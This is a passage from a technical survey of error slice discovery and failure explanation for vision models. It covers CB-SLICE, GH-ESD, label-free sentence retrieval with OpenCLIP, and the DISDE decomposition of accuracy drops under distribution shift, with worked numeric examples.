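Here ĉ_i is the predicted probability of the concept, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average T_i over a class's errors and clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

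With one way of training the concept models, CB-SLICE reached a Precision@10 of 0.83 on Waterbirds, against 0.62 for Domino. It scored 0.84 against 0.64 on CelebA, and 0.91 against 0.86 on cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors.

Its explanations are more interesting than the scores. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a water background alone was not enough to cause an error. In one failing group, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds. In the data, about 94% of medium-sized birds were waterbirds, as were nearly all of those pictured with a lake behind them. This explains how the model reached the wrong label, but not why it misjudged the birds' size.

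In other groups, the model got every relevant concept right and still gave the wrong label. For a classifier that predicted sex, one such group was men with blond hair and without a big nose. They made up about 1.5% of the men in CelebA, while about 22% of the women had the same two traits. The classifier had seen each trait often, but rarely both together in a man.

The main drawback of CB-SLICE is that it needs a concept bottleneck model and a good list of concepts. An engineer with an ordinary network would have to train a substitute, which may fail for different reasons than the original. Konforti and colleagues reply that concept bottleneck models are catching up in accuracy and that developers can build them on top of existing networks.

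### Searching for failures in objects and regions

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for failures among individual objects and image regions rather than whole images. If a detector finds twenty cars in a street image and misses one, counting the whole image as an error attributes the error to everything in it. Averaging over the image can hide the missed car, as probably happened with the rickshaws in the Indian street scenes.

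A language model first reads a short description of the task and proposes conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" or "bicycle at night". It proposes more from a VLM's captions of regions in the target images. The VLM then answers whether each region matches each condition. A softmax over the VLM's scores for "yes" and "no" turns each answer into a number c between 0 and 1.

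GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as c rises. To test this, it sorts the regions with c above 0.5, slides a window along them and fits a line within each window. The steepest slope must exceed 0.2. In one example, the hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks passed, but the one about very distant cars failed because the errors showed no consistent trend.

Choosing the steepest of many slopes raises the risk of a false positive. The team also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which performed about as well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 against 0.77) and remained stable when they corrected for the number of hypotheses.

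GH-ESD was tested on a new benchmark of about 12,000 photographs, created because no suitable one existed. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 groups of images on which these models failed. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours finding the members of each group. On the detection part of the benchmark, GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a method that combines tags.

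GH-ESD also produced only 102 groups, against HiBug2's 3,666. About 74% of its groups were relevant to a known failure, against 36% for HiBug2. The language model that judged relevance had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured them. Still, a failure such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck" is hard to express as a set of separate tags.

The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions outside the 42 groups with correct answers to keep the test on groups whose membership they knew. This removed other errors that could have misled a method. Hypotheses based on the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 by themselves, while those based on the images scored 0.21. Most of the success came from difficulties that a language model could anticipate, so failures specific to one dataset may be harder to find.

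They also tested whether a found group could help repair a model. Retraining a detector on bicycle images raised its mean average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised it to 33.6.

### What planted failures can test

Scores from different papers can differ widely even when the method and dataset have the same names. On Waterbirds, Domino has a Precision@10 of 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues' test of an ordinary network. One possible reason is the choice of validation images. In the official Waterbirds validation set, bird type is not correlated with background. Konforti and colleagues replaced that set with images resampled from the training data, where landbirds on water are rare and therefore harder to find.

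Waterbirds may also be too easy a test to separate good methods from mediocre ones. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, with object and context linked at strengths of 75%, 90% and 95%. On this test, Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27, while GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69.

Calculating Precision@10 also requires knowing the planted groups in advance. The evaluator compares each planted group with every group the method found and counts the best match. An engineer without this knowledge has to work out which of the found groups is the important one.

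With real photographs, the list of known failure groups is also incomplete, so a group that matches none of the planted ones could be a false alarm or a real failure that nobody knew about. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated predictions in which errors outside the planted group occurred at random.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, used artificial images of simple shapes instead. They trained networks to report whether a square was present, but mislabeled chosen combinations, such as a square with a circle. The networks were almost always wrong on those combinations and about 99% accurate on everything else. The researchers could therefore measure the false discovery rate, the share of reported groups that match no real failure.

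Coloured shapes with deliberately wrong labels are very different from photographs of a street at night. To address this, Plumb and colleagues repeated their experiments with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and found the same trends. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) instead uses a measure of coherence that requires no planted groups.

### Coherent groups that mislead

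A group of images can be coherent and still mislead people about where a model fails. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the 10% that the model gets wrong. Anyone who sees that group will notice the people and may conclude that the model can't recognise zebras near people at all.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people correctly describe a model's failures. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 COCO images and asked them to describe where the model was failing. The researchers then gathered images that fitted each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object's class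 as a whole.

Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 73% of those based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% of those based on groups from Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot. Descriptions based on random misclassified images were correct 35% of the time. Only Domino's advantage over random images was statistically significant.

A group's coherence did not indicate whether its description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct only 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three participants described each group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the groups.

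Johnson and colleagues were not surprised, since these methods are designed to return images on which the model makes many errors. They suggest also showing users counterexamples, which are images that fit the description but that the model gets right. PRIME partly does this already, because it calculates accuracy over every image with the chosen tags. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, so an engineer would need to run the model on all the images of landbirds by lakes before concluding that it usually fails on them.

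## Describing failing conditions in words, with or without labels

Nearly all the methods above require someone to label the target images first, to identify which ones the model got wrong. For segmentation, that means giving every pixel a class, and a team that wants to try its model in a new city may not have the time or money. Csurka and colleagues define a failure mode as a sentence describing images on which the model scores well below its average for the target set, and they developed a way to look for such sentences without labels. They call the problem language-based error explainability. Their method takes a trained model, a set of target images and a list of candidate sentences, and selects a few sentences from the list. Ideally, these describe the images on which the model fails but not those on which it succeeds.

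### The procedure

1. Split the target set into easy and hard images. Without labels, the method uses the entropy of the model's output. Images more than 0.2 standard deviations above the average entropy are hard, those more than 0.2 below it are easy, and the method ignores the rest. With labels, measured performance can replace entropy.
2. Embed the images with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and cluster the hard and easy images separately, into 15 clusters each. The clustering algorithm starts with every image on its own and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The average embedding of a cluster serves as its centre.
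3. Pair each hard cluster with the easy cluster whose centre is most similar to its own.
4. Embed the sentences with OpenCLIP too, measure the cosine similarity between each sentence and each centre, and keep three sentences for every hard cluster.
5. Pool the sentences from all the hard clusters. With 15 clusters, the final answer has at most 45.

Comparing a hard cluster with the nearest easy one helps exclude descriptions that fit both. For example, a hard cluster of foggy streets matches "an image with vehicle on the road", but so do most street images, so that sentence doesn't explain the failure. The nearest easy cluster should show similar streets on which the model is more certain, so a sentence that fits the hard cluster much better than the easy one is a better candidate for the cause.

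Because the thresholds depend on the average, some images will count as hard even if the model never fails. If the entropies followed a bell curve, about 42% of the images would be hard and 42% easy. In the earlier example of a model that got 200 of 1,000 street images wrong, the model would have gotten over half of the 420 hard images right, even if entropy ranked the images perfectly.

### Four rules for choosing sentences

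Csurka and colleagues compare four rules for the fourth step. The example below uses invented similarities for a hard cluster of foggy streets and its nearest easy cluster, and each rule keeps two sentences instead of three.

| Sentence ("An image ...") | Hard | Easy | Difference | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "taken in a dull weather" | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 | TopS, FPDiff |
| "with vehicle on the road" | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | TopS |
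| "taken in a foggy weather" | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 | SetDiff, PDiff, FPDiff |
| "with low contrast" | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 | SetDiff |
| "taken in a windy weather" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | PDiff |

TopS keeps the sentences most similar to the hard cluster without comparing them to the easy one, so it returns the useless sentence about vehicles. SetDiff first removes every sentence whose similarity to the easy cluster is above 0.25, then keeps the remaining sentences most similar to the hard cluster. The cutoff removes "dull weather" even though that sentence fits the hard cluster best.

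PDiff ranks the sentences by the difference between the two similarities. This can favor a poor description, as in the last row, where "windy weather" comes first only because it fits the easy cluster even worse than the hard one. FPDiff is a filtered version of PDiff that considers only sentences whose similarity to the hard cluster is above 0.25.

A cosine of 0.25 is above the average similarity between the team's sentences and images, which was about 0.17. Even good captions have low cosine similarity to their pictures because CLIP tends to place text and pictures in separate regions of its embedding space.

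### How the team scored the answers

The answer key S* contains every sentence on the list that meets the threshold definition of a failure mode. Let R_i be the sentences kept for hard cluster i, and R the pooled set. Two of the measures concern single clusters, and the team averages them over all the hard clusters:

- The hardness ratio, |R_i ∩ S*| / |R_i|, is the share of a cluster's sentences that are in the answer key.
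- The coverage ratio is the share of the cluster's images that a sentence fits, averaged over the sentences in R_i.

The other two compare the pooled answer with the key:

- The true positive rate, |R ∩ S*| / |S*|, is the share of the answer key that the method found.
- The Jaccard index, |R ∩ S*| / |R ∪ S*|, also penalises wrong sentences.

Suppose a method returns 20 different sentences, the key contains 30, and 12 appear in both. The true positive rate is 12/30, or 0.40, and the Jaccard index is 12/38, or about 0.32. If the method returns a correct sentence for ten clusters, that sentence counts ten times towards the average hardness ratio but once towards these two measures.

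Both the key and the coverage ratio depend on knowing which images each sentence fits. Where the datasets did not record this, the team turned each sentence into a yes-or-no question and asked two vision-language models, OFA and LLaVA. A sentence counted as fitting an image only if both models answered yes. LLaVA is built on CLIP and OFA is not, so using both reduced the risk of CLIP being used to check its own results.

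The team checked this arrangement against the human annotations of WildDash 2. The combined answers were right 83% of the time, but they found only 38% of the true matches and wrongly matched 9.5% of the images that a sentence did not fit. If those rates held for an object present in 2% of images, only about one in 13 of the matched images would contain it, so the average score for that sentence would mostly reflect images without the object. The method never uses these matches, so the weakness lies in the answer key, but it makes the scores for rare conditions hard to trust.

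### Street scenes in bad weather, in India and around the world

For the main experiment, Csurka and colleagues trained a segmentation model on Cityscapes using ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. They wrote 148 sentences about street content, road conditions and image quality, and split the images by entropy.

| Target set | Rule | Hardness ratio | Coverage ratio | True positive rate | Jaccard index |
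|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | TopS | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| | SetDiff | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| | PDiff | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| | FPDiff | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| IDD | TopS | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | SetDiff | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| | PDiff | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| | FPDiff | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| WildDash 2 | TopS | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
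| | SetDiff | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| | PDiff | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| | FPDiff | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

TopS has the highest coverage everywhere, as expected, since it picks the sentences closest to each cluster. But high coverage did not help on IDD, where only 2% of its sentences were in the key. It returned sentences about rickshaws, traffic and suburban scenes, which describe Indian streets well but not the images on which the model does badly.

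The results were best on WildDash 2. All four rules returned "taken at night", "of a tunnel" and "with reflection on the road", all of which were in the key. The contrasting rules did clearly better than TopS on this dataset.

On ACDC, only TopS returned "taken at night", which was in the answer key and was the main cause of failure. The contrasting rules are meant to discard whatever a hard cluster shares with the closest easy cluster, and they missed this description because the easy clusters closest to the hard night clusters also contained night images. For example, if "taken at night" has a similarity of 0.32 to the hard cluster and 0.31 to the easy one, SetDiff removes it, and the difference of 0.01 puts it near the bottom of the other two rankings.

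Fog and rain were false positives. All four rules returned "taken in a foggy weather" and three returned the sentence about rain, but neither sentence was in the answer key. Both described their clusters correctly, but the two conditions narrowly missed the threshold because ACDC's average is already low. Csurka and colleagues suggest treating these as less severe false positives, which seems fair, since an engineer checking whether fog harms a Cityscapes model would probably want to see it listed.

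TopS also has the highest hardness ratio on ACDC and the lowest true positive rate. This suggests that it found a few important conditions and returned them for many clusters, while PDiff found more of the conditions in the key but also more wrong ones. Since the two methods missed different conditions, someone inspecting a new target set could reasonably run both.

### Objects in unusual places, and ImageNet

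The method also works on classifiers. The NICO++ experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on six classes, each of which appeared mostly in one context, such as mammals among rocks or water vehicles on water. The link between class and context had a strength of 75%, 85% or 95%. The dataset's labels show which of 130 sentences fit each image, so these results don't depend on OFA and LLaVA.

With an entropy split, FPDiff found 54%, 56% and 45% of the key at the three strengths, compared with 36%, 25% and 29% for TopS. The sentences it returned at 85% included "train in the rocks" and "birds in the water", combinations the training set rarely contained.

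Most of the advantage of contrasting disappeared when the team used the class labels to analyse each class separately. At 95%, TopS found 82% of the key and FPDiff found 79%, and both had a hardness ratio of 0.47. Some of the improvement over the entropy split may come from having more clusters, since each of the six classes had its own five hard clusters.

The per-class version also allowed a comparison of the groups themselves, before any sentences are chosen. Csurka and colleagues measured Precision@10 against Domino and FACTS, a related method that learns its groups from the probabilities of all six classes. They formed the groups on images with the same imbalance as the training set and tested them on balanced images:

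| Method | 75% link | 85% link | 95% link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| FACTS | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Split and cluster | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Splitting and clustering does about as well as FACTS when the link is weakest, but falls behind as the link gets stronger. The team thinks clustering had too few examples, since some combinations had only two images. FACTS can avoid this problem because the model's probability for "mammal" on a picture of a plant is a clue that the picture shows rocks.

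ImageNet was much harder. Csurka and colleagues tested three networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B1 and ViT-B-16) with a list of 1,417 sentences, again one class at a time. The hard set for each class contained images of that class that the model missed and images of other classes that the model wrongly assigned to that class. Results were nearly the same for all three networks. TopS had a hardness ratio of 0.23 to 0.24, the other rules had 0.13 to 0.19, and no rule had a Jaccard index above 0.10.

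One hard cluster for "acoustic guitar" shows why contrasting worsened the results. It contained electric guitars and banjos that the model had misclassified as acoustic guitars, and TopS correctly returned "electric guitar" and "banjo". But CLIP is poor at separating such similar objects, so the same sentences also ranked high for the easy cluster of real acoustic guitars, and the contrasting rules tended to drop them. These rules did better when the cause was easier for CLIP to distinguish. In another cluster, the model had missed acoustic guitars played on a stage, and all four rules returned a sentence about a stage.

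In some clusters that contained both missed and wrongly included images, even a person would struggle to say what the images had in common beyond the object. The sentences returned for these clusters fitted some of the images but did not explain the errors.

The class label also helps in interpreting the method's output. Without it, "An image of a water snake" could mean that the model misses water snakes or that it mistakes other snakes for them. Similarly, a beach background may help a model recognise a swimsuit but make it miss a cow. Csurka and colleagues therefore chose not to run the method on all of ImageNet at once.

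### Confident mistakes and what labels change

Splitting by entropy assumes that a model is less certain when it is wrong. If a model gives a pixel a 0.97 probability of being "road" and divides the remaining 0.03 equally among the other 18 Cityscapes classes, the entropy is about 0.22, out of a maximum of 2.94. The entropy is the same whether the prediction is correct or the pixel actually shows a pedestrian's coat.

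An image on which the model makes many confident mistakes therefore goes into the easy set. The failure is then missing from the hard clusters, and the condition that caused it appears in the easy ones. If the model is confidently wrong on many night images, "taken at night" will describe both hard and easy clusters, so the contrasting rules will drop it.

Night images can end up on the easy side because the model was confidently wrong on them or because it did well on them. The model in the earlier example got 120 of 200 night images right, so even a perfect split would put some night images on the easy side. Either explanation could account for the easy night images in the ACDC result.

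To see which, one can compare the entropy split with splits based on true labels. Csurka and colleagues tried two on ACDC, one using pixel accuracy and one using mean IoU:

| Rule | Hardness ratio: entropy | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | True positive rate: entropy | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopS | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| SetDiff | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
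| PDiff | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| FPDiff | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the mean IoU split, the contrasting rules recovered "taken at night", "taken in the evening" and "taken at dusk". Their hardness ratios more than doubled, and coverage also rose, from 0.45 to 0.79 for PDiff. This suggests that confident mistakes are a large part of the problem, because night images with low entropy evidently had low IoU.

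Labels did not help the method find more conditions overall. The true positive rate stayed the same for SetDiff and FPDiff and fell for PDiff. When the team switched from entropy to labels, the rules gained night but lost "with road barrier on the road", "with rail track on the road", "with motion blur" and "with underexposure". They detected fog and rain with either split.

The metric calculated from the labels also matters. Splitting by pixel accuracy was hardly better than splitting by entropy, probably because a model can miss every pedestrian and still label most pixels correctly. Mean IoU has a built-in advantage in this test because the reference answers are also based on it.

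Correcting the confidence values before splitting would not remove the problem. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's class scores by one number before the softmax. That number is chosen on labelled validation images so that confidence matches accuracy. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested Cityscapes models on the same two datasets, IDD and ACDC, and found that temperature scaling brought only marginal relative gains in calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on 3% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.97, and those errors would still look easy.

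A team that can label only a few hundred target images should include some from the easy set as well as the hard set. Labeling a random sample of the easy set would let the team estimate how many confident mistakes it contains.

### Limits of the list and the settings

The method can only return sentences that are on the list. Csurka and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying three lists on WildDash 2, with these results for FPDiff:

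| Sentence list | Number of sentences | Hardness ratio | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in the dataset's annotations | 74 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Written by the team | 148 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 1,016 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The annotation list covers only things that appear in the images, such as "tunnel" or "bus", and leaves out darkness and blur. Only five of its sentences qualified as failure modes. FPDiff found three of them, which explains its high true positive rate. But it had to give three sentences to every cluster, including the many that showed none of those five things, so nine in ten of its answers were wrong.

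GPT-3.5's list has the opposite fault. It contains many near-duplicates, as well as phrases such as "pajama weather" and a "dystopian road". Most of the sentences FPDiff chose from it were correct, but FPDiff returns at most 45 sentences, so it cannot recover hundreds of paraphrases. The true positive rate of 0.07 therefore understates how useful the result is to a reader who only needs to see night mentioned once.

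Some failures are difficult to put on a list of things visible in the image because they come from something missing. *LADDER* (2024) defines an error slice as the images of a class that lack some attribute, such as images of patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube. A classifier that has learned to rely on the tube makes more errors on these images than on images of collapsed lungs in general. The list would not include the absence of a tube unless someone had thought of it.

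The number of clusters also affects the results. On IDD, using one hard and one easy cluster gave very poor results, because the average of thousands of varied street images does not resemble any one condition. Using more clusters raised the true positive rate for every rule, but the other measures did not improve along with it, and the team considers 15 a reasonable compromise. The 15 clusters on IDD were still very mixed, and bad weather was too rare in the dataset to form its own clusters. Keeping more sentences per cluster also raised the true positive rate and the Jaccard index.

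Csurka and colleagues could compare these settings because they had labels from which to build an answer key. Without labels, a user would have to rely on the defaults or inspect the clusters by eye.

### Newer methods that write their own sentences

Csurka and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed list with captions of the target images, but they expected this to require too many resources and to need repeating for each new target set. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) had already done something similar on a smaller scale, describing only the problem images and collecting the words their descriptions had in common. For images of ants that a classifier had labelled as bees, one such word was "flower". The method requires knowing which images the model got wrong.

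Free descriptions can be hard to group. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that image tags differ so much between images that they rarely form groups large enough to examine. It therefore generates attributes, such as "object pose", each with a set of possible values, such as "standing" and "lying down". It aims for attributes that could make one class look like another, since a list of an image's contents may have nothing to do with the errors.

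*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) applies the idea to robots and self-driving cars. The method sorts recordings of known failures, including the moments before and after each one, into named types such as "Rear-End Collisions: Insufficient Following Distance". Because every recording shows a failure, a feature they share might be just as common when nothing goes wrong. Csurka and colleagues use easy clusters to guard against this problem.

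GH-ESD, by Zhang and colleagues, takes its sentences from both captions and a language model's general knowledge. Only 14% of the patterns from the two sources overlapped, which is a good reason to use both. GH-ESD removes the fixed list but still needs labels to test the sentences.

Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) use no labelled data in *Classifier-to-Bias*. A language model proposes possible biases from a description of the classification task, a retrieval system collects images that represent each one, and the classifier is tested on those images. The researchers call the method the first bias discovery framework that needs no labelled data, although Csurka and colleagues' 2024 entropy version also needed none. A larger difference is that the test images come from a search rather than from the user's target set. The method can therefore provide evidence that a classifier does badly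 in snow, but not that snow explains its errors in a particular city.

*CUBIC* (2025) does not need examples of failures either. It takes the text embedding of a broad label shared by the whole dataset, for example "bird", and measures how the embedding moves when a concept such as "on water" is added. If w is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, the influence of the concept is roughly

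(embedding of "bird on water" − embedding of "bird") · w

A large value means that the concept pushes predictions towards one of the classes. This avoids the problem of confident mistakes because the calculation doesn't use the model's confidence. However, the classifier must work on embeddings shared by text and images, and a concept that influences predictions may still cause few errors.

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode as a combination of concepts, such as a nearby pedestrian and bad weather, under which a vision-language model consistently goes wrong. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so the paper's system, REVELIO, can test only some of them. One of its two search procedures extends the most promising combinations while keeping them varied. The other estimates the failure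 rates of untested combinations and uses random draws from those estimates to choose what to test next, so it also tests combinations whose failure rates are uncertain. In REVELIO's tests on driving scenes, models often failed to account for major obstructions and recommended actions that would have led to simulated crashes. The search covers more conditions than a list of sentences would, but it is limited to combinations of the concepts supplied to it.

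Two further methods write hypotheses and then test them with experiments. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) proposes several features that a classifier may be too sensitive to, observes the classifier's scores in repeated experiments, and states a conclusion only when the results support it. One conclusion was that a dog classifier gives higher scores to white dogs. The *NEMO* benchmark (ICML 2026) comes with SciTX, a method that explains individual misclassified images. SciTX generates possible causes, alters the image to test each one, and selects the cause whose alteration moves the prediction furthest towards the correct class. It outperformed methods that retrieve sentences from a fixed collection, and AI practitioners ranked its explanations first. However, it needs the correct class, so it cannot start from unlabelled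 images.

Testing a description of a failing condition requires enough images that match it. GH-ESD generated the plausible hypothesis that a detector fails on cars largely hidden by trees, but the target set had too few such cars to test it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete, and they expect people will still need to take part in the search.

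## Dividing a drop in accuracy among its sources

An engineer who knows that a model fails at night still doesn't know how much of a drop in its score night explains. A target set usually differs from the training set in several ways at once, and each difference may need its own repair. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) that divides the rise in a model's average error into three parts:

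- **Harder mix**: the target set has more of the familiar images that the model already found hard.
- **Changed relation**: on the kinds of image that both sets contain, the model makes more errors in the target set, because the relation between image and label has changed.
- **New cases**: the model does badly on images that were rare or absent in training.

A second method from the same year uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total. It can give more detailed results but needs a causal graph.

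### Why the obvious split fails

Suppose a model has these error rates, with the training column measured on held-out images from the training distribution:

| | Share of training set | Share of target set | Training error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Dusk | 20% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Night | 0% | 40% | none | 50% |

The average error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7% in training and 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.4 × 50 = 29% on the target set, a rise of 22 points.

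The obvious way to divide those 22 points is to change one thing at a time. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the target distribution, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's expected error on images of kind x under each. Changing the mix of images first and the error rates second gives

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

Calculating E_Q[R_P] requires the training error on night images, but the training set had none. If an engineer assumes that error would have been 10%, the mix accounts for 3 points of the drop and the changed relation for 19. If the engineer assumes 50%, the mix accounts for 19 points and the changed relation for 3. No amount of data from the two sets can show which assumption is right. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves more generally that a concept shift averaged over the target images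 has no definite value when some of them fall where the training distribution has no images.

### The telescoping sum

Cai and colleagues compare R_P and R_Q only on a shared distribution S, which contains nothing that is missing from either set. Adding and subtracting the two averages over S gives a sum in which the intermediate terms cancel:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

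The three brackets are the harder mix, the changed relation and the new cases. If p and q are the densities of images in the two sets, the density of S is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where both densities are large and zero where either is zero. In the example, it gives 0.8 × 0.3/1.1 = 0.218 for day, 0.2 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.12 for dusk and 0 for night. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives a shared distribution of 64.5% day and 35.5% dusk.

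| Mix of images | Error rates | Average error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 7.0% | |
| Shared | Training | 8.5% | 1.5 (harder mix) |
| Shared | Target | 12.1% | 3.5 (changed relation) |
| Target | Target | 29.0% | 16.9 (new cases) |

(The changes come from unrounded averages.) An engineer reading this table would collect and label night images before trying anything else.

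Night images account for about 15.2 of the last part's 16.9 points. The other 1.7 arise because dusk makes up half of the target set's non-night images but only 35.5% of the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two parts that concern the mix of images can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating these parts as similar in practice.

It also doesn't isolate darkness as a cause. Suppose the target images came from a camera that adds noise in low light, and this noise raised the error at dusk from 15% to 25%. The noise probably raises the error at night too. But there is no training error at night for comparison, so DISDE attributes the entire effect of the night errors to new cases, and the 3.5 points understate the camera's effect.

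The shared distribution can also be defined as the smaller of p and q at each point, which splits the drop into 2, 4 and 16 percentage points and leads to the same decision. Another definition uses p + q wherever the smaller density is at least a fraction ε of the larger. With ε = 0.3, the parts are 1.1, 3.1 and 17.8. With ε = 0.5, day no longer counts as shared, and the parts become 8, 10 and 4. Cai and colleagues saw this sensitivity to ε in their own data and advise against the threshold definition.

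### Getting the weights from a domain classifier

Real images don't arrive sorted into three kinds, and nobody can write down the density of a photograph. DISDE needs only a ratio of densities, which a domain classifier can estimate. The classifier learns to tell training images from target images, and if it sees equal numbers of both, its ideal output for an image is the probability

π(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

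Dividing s by p shows that this is also, up to a constant, the weight that turns the training set into a sample from S. The weight for a target image is 1 − π(x). So the images in each set that get the most weight are those that look most like images from the other set.

| | Weight in training set | Weighted count per 1,000 | Weight in target set | Weighted count per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
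| Day | 0.27 | 218 | 0.73 | 218 |
| Dusk | 0.60 | 120 | 0.40 | 120 |
| Night | no images | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets now have the same mix. The model's weighted average error estimates E_S[R_P] on the training images and E_S[R_Q] on the target images. When target images make up a share α of the pool instead of half, both weights must be divided by (1 − α)π + α(1 − π). Otherwise a large training set would make even typical target images look like training images.

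DISDE's domain classifier can be trained without labels, but measuring the model's errors requires a labelled sample of target images. This sample can be smaller than the one needed to train a new model. The domain classifier should be applied only to images it was not fitted to, so Cai and colleagues rotate the data through several splits. They recommend resampling the images many times to get a standard error for each part of the accuracy drop.

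The method also requires a score that is an average over examples, so it does not apply directly to F1 or to IoU computed over a whole test set. A segmentation team could instead use the share of wrong pixels per image, though this gives more weight to classes that cover many pixels, such as road and sky.

### Three checks on census data

Cai and colleagues first tested DISDE on tables of US census data, where they knew what they had changed. A model predicted whether a person had a job.

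| Training data | Target | Harder mix | Changed relation | New cases | Repair | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Add data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

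In the first row, education was not among the model's inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. Two people with identical inputs therefore had different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE correctly classified this as a change in the relation between inputs and employment, and adding education as an input fixed the problem without a new dataset from Maryland.

The third row is less clear-cut. Reweighting worked very well, even though new cases were still the largest part of the drop, and someone who looked only at the largest part would have collected new data instead. Unlike in the second row, the harder mix had grown from almost nothing to 2 points, a sign that the training set contained some useful examples of older people. The three parts help in choosing a repair, but they aren't enough to decide on one.

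### Which images count as alike

Census records have only a few dozen columns and many people share similar values, whereas two photographs almost never have similar pixels. Even large, varied image collections are easy to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network identified which of three web-scale datasets a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

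High accuracy in the domain classifier is a problem for DISDE. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) proves that if every possible example has at least a probability η of belonging to each group, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. So if a domain classifier is right 99% of the time, some images have a 1% chance or less of coming from one of the sets.

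The estimates then depend on very few images. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training images have weight 0.001 and ten have weight 0.5. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 14. The weights may also be wrong. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) points out that when two finite samples happen not to overlap, a classifier can become arbitrarily certain even though the true density ratio is moderate. According to the paper, estimation on raw inputs is close to impossible in such cases without enormous amounts of data.

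DISDE can use any description Z of an image in place of its pixels, such as the time of day, a list of tags or an embedding. This makes the method workable, but it also means that the answer depends on Z. The middle part now includes every change among images that Z treats as alike, whether or not the correct label for any given image has changed. The same 22 points divide as follows, if the camera adds noise only in low light:

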